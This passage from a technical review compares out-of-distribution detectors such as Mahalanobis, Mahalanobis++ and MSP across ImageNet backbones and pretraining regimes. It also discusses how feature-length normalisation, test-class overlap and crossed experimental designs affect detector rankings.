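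### How far do these results reach?

Krumpl and colleagues used only ResNet-50 in their main experiment, but they also tested four vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K with different methods. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better for OOD detection. KNN, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM again performed fairly well, while detectors that reshape activations did much worse. Four networks are too few to estimate how strongly training recipes and detectors interact in transformers.

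Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found a similar link between training and rankings on small images. They measured how tightly a network's features gather around their class means and how closely those means line up with the weights of the last layer. Networks that were more alike on these measures had more similar detector rankings, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 in four groups of networks. The correlations remained between 0.32 and 0.59 after controlling for performance on ID images, which supports the view that accuracy is not the main reason the rankings change.

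They also tried to use the geometry to choose detectors for a new network without any OOD images. On small images, their method, trained on one convolutional architecture, produced useful shortlists of detectors for another. But on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well, so an operator can't yet rely on this method to avoid testing.

None of these comparisons proves which ingredient of a recipe causes a detector to fail. TorchVision 2 adds several ingredients at once, and the comparison of features covers only four networks. To separate their effects, researchers would need to add MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing to the standard recipe one at a time and in combination, train several networks for each version, and run every detector on all of them.

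## Can results from different architectures and pretraining be compared?

A new detector on one backbone can't be compared fairly with an old detector on another, because changing the backbone can change FPR95 by much more than the gap between two good detectors. Pretraining, the training a network gets before it learns the 1,000 ImageNet classes, can even reverse the detectors' ranking.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the set of unknown objects from ImageNet's own validation images. The lowest FPR95 was 80.2% on a ResNet-50 and 64.4% on DINOv3-7B, a transformer with about 260 times as many parameters. That 15.8-point difference is much larger than the best detector's lead over the runner-up, which was 2.1 points on the ResNet-50 and 2.8 on DINOv3-7B. The choice of detector still matters, since the worst one on DINOv3-7B had an FPR95 of 94.2%.

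Relative Mahalanobis++ performed best on both backbones. It is relative Mahalanobis computed on features rescaled to length one. Suppose a paper introduces this detector on DINOv3-7B and copies the MSP result from a paper that used the ResNet-50. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Backbone | MSP | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 | 80.2 |
| DINOv3-7B | 80.2 | 64.4 |

The paper would report an improvement of 21.4 points. Changing the detector first, on the ResNet-50, adds 5.6 points, and then changing the backbone adds the other 15.8. Changing the backbone first adds 5.6 points, and then changing the detector adds 15.8. The split depends on the order because the new detector helps much more on DINOv3-7B than on the ResNet-50. Readers can see this only if the paper reports results for all four combinations of detector and backbone.

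### Eleven detectors on 26 classifiers

In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues ran eleven detectors on 26 ImageNet-1K classifiers and averaged FPR95 over NINCO's 64 classes. The table shows some of their results in percent. ImageNet-21K is the full ImageNet collection, and JFT contains 300 million images. "Scaled cosine" applies a softmax to the cosine similarities between an image's features and the class means.

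| Backbone | Pretraining | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 | Mahalanobis, 27.5 |
| BiT (ResNet-101) | ImageNet-21K | 67.8 | 50.0 | 45.1 | ViM, 40.7 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.1 | 62.8 | 53.8 | ReAct, 37.4 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | ImageNet-21K | 50.7 | 62.9 | 51.6 | cosine, 45.4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT | 63.2 | 87.4 | 68.7 | maximum logit, 55.7 |
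| ResNet-50 | none | 72.4 | 85.9 | 69.5 | scaled cosine, 62.1 |

Mahalanobis on the ViT was the best combination, but Mahalanobis was the best method only on two versions of that ViT. It was worse than MSP on 11 of the 26 classifiers, by up to 24 points. Relative Mahalanobis was much more consistent. It was worse than MSP on only four classifiers, and never by more than 5.5 points.

Seven of the eleven detectors came first on at least one classifier. Scaled cosine came first most often, on ten classifiers, but its lowest FPR95 was 39.1%, well above the 27.5% that Mahalanobis reached on the ViT. Someone who can choose both the backbone and the detector should therefore choose differently from someone who already has a classifier.

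Even two backbones with the same architecture can give very different results. ReAct accepted 97.4% of the NINCO images on this ResNet-50, but only 55.8% on the standard ResNet-50 in Park and colleagues' results. A different training recipe can cause such a failure (see the previous section).

In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, a large survey of ImageNet classifiers, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) had also found that vision transformers did exceptionally well. CLIP's results were also promising, even without training on ImageNet's labels. On NINCO, however, the better of two such CLIP models had a mean FPR95 of 67.1%, worse than all 26 classifiers when each used its best detector. The survey used a different test set, COOD, whose contamination may explain part of the disagreement.

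### Repairing Mahalanobis by changing the feature length

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein, who had also worked on NINCO, offer an explanation for why Mahalanobis works on some backbones and fails on others. If the features $h$ of class $c$ fit the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis, with mean $\mu_c$ and shared covariance $\Sigma$, their expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h \rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\,\Sigma$$

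With many features, the actual length should stay close to this value. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1 has a length of about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7.

Müller and Hein compared this prediction with the features of a SwinV2-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Feature lengths varied far more than the Gaussian model predicts, both between classes and within them. The usual training loss doesn't force features to have equal lengths, so the variation can differ between networks, even those with the same architecture. Some ViTs had very uneven lengths, but those trained with "augreg", a specific combination of augmentation and regularisation, had lengths that roughly matched the prediction. These include the ViT that did so well on NINCO.

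Uneven feature lengths can make the detector score images in the wrong order. Suppose that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and that a class mean has length 10. An ID image's features point in the same direction as the mean but have length 20, so their squared distance from the mean is 100. An OOD image's features have length 4 and point 60° away from the mean, so their squared distance is $100 + 16 - 2 \times 10 \times 4 \times 0.5$, or 76. The detector therefore scores the OOD image as more in-distribution than the ID image. After rescaling the mean and both feature vectors to length one, the squared distances are 0 for the ID image and 1 for the OOD image.

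On the SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis generally rated images with long features as more likely to be OOD than images with short features, whether the images were actually ID or OOD. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the features of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. This also helps explain why Mahalanobis classifies black frames and other plain images as ID, since these tend to produce weak activations and therefore short features.

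Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and covariance, and doing the same with each test image. On the SwinV2-B, this also makes the classes' variances more alike. The variance of a class in a random direction typically differed from the shared variance by about 51% before normalisation and 35% afterwards. On the augreg ViT, it differed by about 22% both before and after.

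The fit is still imperfect. The SwinV2-B detector rejected ID images from 634 classes before normalisation and 728 afterwards, but rejecting 5% of the validation images at random would include roughly 900 classes.

Müller and Hein tested 16 detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers, using the five OpenOOD v1.5 test sets. Normalisation lowered the mean FPR95 of Mahalanobis on 41 of the classifiers. The exceptions were two augreg ViTs, whose features did not need it, and a ResNet-50, where FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. The average over all 44 classifiers fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On three networks where Mahalanobis had failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 synthetic unit tests, the normalised version failed none.

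These results change both the assessment of Mahalanobis and which backbone looks best. With plain Mahalanobis, FPR95 was 25.7% on the augreg ViT-B and 41.8% on a larger Swin transformer, SwinV2-L. With normalised features, it was 28.3% on the ViT-B and 24.7% on the SwinV2-L. The SwinV2-L features were already useful for detection, but plain Mahalanobis couldn't use them effectively.

### More pretraining data is not always better

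Two studies tested the same ViT-B architecture after different kinds of pretraining. The table gives the lowest FPR95 (in percent) that any detector reached with each version, out of 11 detectors on NINCO and 21 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Each CLIP row has two networks, which started from different CLIP models. ImageNet-12K is ImageNet-21K without the categories with few images.

| Pretraining | ImageNet-1K accuracy | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
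|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 57.1 | 79.7 |
| CLIP | 86.2 and 86.6 | 53.7 and 49.1 | 77.1 and 77.1 |
| CLIP, then ImageNet-12K | 87.0 and 87.2 | 39.1 and 40.1 | 73.9 and 73.4 |
| ImageNet-21K | 86.0 | 27.5 | 69.0 |

The version pretrained only on ImageNet-21K did best on both test sets, although all four CLIP versions were more accurate. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that accuracy predicted detection well only for MSP. Classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K alone performed about equally well when each used its best detector, whatever their accuracy. A BiT network pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat all of them despite an accuracy of only 82.3%.

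How much ImageNet-21K pretraining helps depends on the architecture and the test set. Seven architectures appear in both studies with and without this pretraining. On NINCO, pretraining lowered the best FPR95 by 8.7 to 29.6 points, with a mean of 17.2. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, it lowered the best FPR95 by 1.3 to 10.7 points, with a mean of 4.7. ViT-B gained the most on both sets, so a study that used only this network would overestimate the general benefit.

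Averages over groups of networks can be misleading. Rozumnyi and colleagues report a mean best FPR95 of 79.0% for networks trained only on ImageNet-1K and a better 75.4% for pretraining on JFT, but the JFT group consists of a single EfficientNet-B7, and the same architecture without JFT reached 74.5%. The version without JFT also did slightly better on NINCO, at 53.7% compared with 55.7%. This pair doesn't isolate the effect of the data either, because JFT pretraining came with a different training method.

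### Had the networks already seen the test classes?

ImageNet-21K contains many of the things in OOD test sets, often with their correct labels. A network pretrained on it may therefore have learned to recognise objects that the benchmark treats as unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues raised this concern about small images, where pretrained networks were good at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Many CIFAR-100 classes also appear in ImageNet-21K, so they were not really new to those networks.

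Bitterwolf and colleagues checked NINCO for the same problem and found that 55 of its 64 classes overlapped with ImageNet-21K categories. If pretraining helps mainly because the network has seen the test classes, it should help much less on the other nine, but they noticed no substantial difference.

The table, based on their published results, shows by how many points ImageNet-21K pretraining lowered FPR95 on each group of classes, averaged over the seven architectures. In the last row, the best detector can differ between networks and between the two groups.

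| Detector | 9 classes without overlap | 55 classes with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.2 | 13.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| Best detector | 19.1 | 18.3 |

With MSP, pretraining helped twice as much on the overlapping classes, as expected if familiarity with the test classes helps. With Mahalanobis, it helped more on the other classes, and with relative Mahalanobis or the best detector, the benefit was almost the same for both groups. Nine classes are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the groups also differ in difficulty. But familiarity can't explain most of the benefit, because pretraining also helped a lot on classes without overlap.

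Nor does having seen a class guarantee that a detector will reject it, as the failure of Mahalanobis on NINCO's fur seals showed.

Overlap is much harder to check for networks trained on web-scale data. DINOv3-7B was trained on about 1.7 billion unlabeled images, which almost certainly show many of the objects in any public test set. If an operator's unfamiliar images show ordinary objects, this pretraining will help as much in use as it does on the benchmark. But the benchmark result may be too optimistic for objects that are also missing from the pretraining data, such as a newly designed product.

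### Choosing a detector from the features

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use measures of neural collapse in a backbone's features to choose a detector. In neural collapse, which often appears late in training, the features of each class shrink towards their mean, and the class means spread out evenly and line up with the weights of the last layer.

They describe each network with eight numbers, all measured on training data. One of them compares the spread within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the spread between class means, $\Sigma_B$:

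$$\frac{1}{C}\,\text{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Sigma_B$. A low value means each class forms a tight cluster compared with the distances between classes. For each detector, a logistic regression uses the eight numbers to estimate the probability that the detector belongs in the top group. The shortlist contains every detector with a probability of at least 50%.

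They fitted the method on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks, both convolutional. The training data were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which all contain small images. A shortlist's regret was the error of its best detector minus the error of the best detector overall. This regret was 55% to 80% lower than that of the strongest single detector used on every network.

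That comparison favours the shortlist. A list of all the detectors would have no regret, but it would not help an operator choose one. A random shortlist of the same length is a fairer baseline, and on ImageNet it did about as well as the method, as the previous section reported. The method also standardises the eight numbers separately for each architecture, which requires measurements from several networks of the new architecture, and an operator may have only one.

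For Mahalanobis, a simpler check may be enough. Anyone with the training images can measure how much the feature lengths vary, and Müller and Hein found that large variation was associated with poor detection. Measuring this variation helps to decide whether to normalise the features, but not whether another detector would do better.

### Every detector on every backbone

In a crossed design, researchers run every detector on every backbone. Müller and Hein ran 16 detectors on 44 classifiers this way, and Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight backbones. Readers can then compare detectors on the same backbone, compare backbones with the same detector, and check whether a detector's lead holds across networks. A crossed design takes fairly little compute with post-hoc detectors, because several can use the same stored features and logits.

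The first design produces 704 means over five test sets. Averaging these again over the backbones has the same problems as averaging over test sets. Ten of the architectures that Müller and Hein tested come in versions with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The table gives their mean FPR95 in percent.

| Detector | With ImageNet-21K | Without | All 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.6 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
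| Energy | 39.3 | 69.7 | 54.5 |
| ViM | 32.9 | 51.3 | 42.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 34.8 | 49.4 | 42.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 28.4 | 43.3 | 35.9 |

MSP and energy perform equally well on average over all 20 networks, but energy beats MSP on all ten pretrained networks and loses to it on seven of the other ten. ViM and Mahalanobis have identical averages, and their ranking also reverses between the two groups. Pretraining may not be the only cause, because the two versions of an architecture may also differ in training recipe or image resolution. Whatever the cause, the average would not help an operator choose between MSP and energy for a particular network.

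The average also depends on which networks the researchers included. The 44 classifiers include eight ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K but only four ResNets, so the ViTs influence the average twice as much. A different collection could easily put energy clearly ahead of or behind MSP.

A single unusual network can have a large effect too. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, plain Mahalanobis had an FPR95 of 95.5%, which adds more than a point to its average over the 44 classifiers. A version of ASH had the lowest FPR95 of all 16 detectors on the same network, at 40.6%, but its average over the 44 classifiers was 90.7%, not much better than random scores. ASH's first place on the standard ResNet-50, reported in earlier sections, is therefore no reason to use it on a transformer.

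Lee and Kang also report each detector's result on its worst backbone. Ranking detectors by this result, like ranking them by their worst test set, can make the order depend on a single case. In Müller and Hein's comparison, Mahalanobis was about ten points better than MSP on average, but its worst result was 95.5%, compared with 72.0% for MSP.

Counting the backbones on which one detector beats another shows how consistent an improvement is. Lee and Kang's VarRatio beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 backbones across ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Such a count is good evidence for choosing a default detector for an untested network, but an operator who already has a classifier should use the results for that classifier. On the largest augreg ViT, plain Mahalanobis had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis++ (21.0% versus 23.9%), although Mahalanobis++ was 7.6 points better on average over the 44 classifiers.
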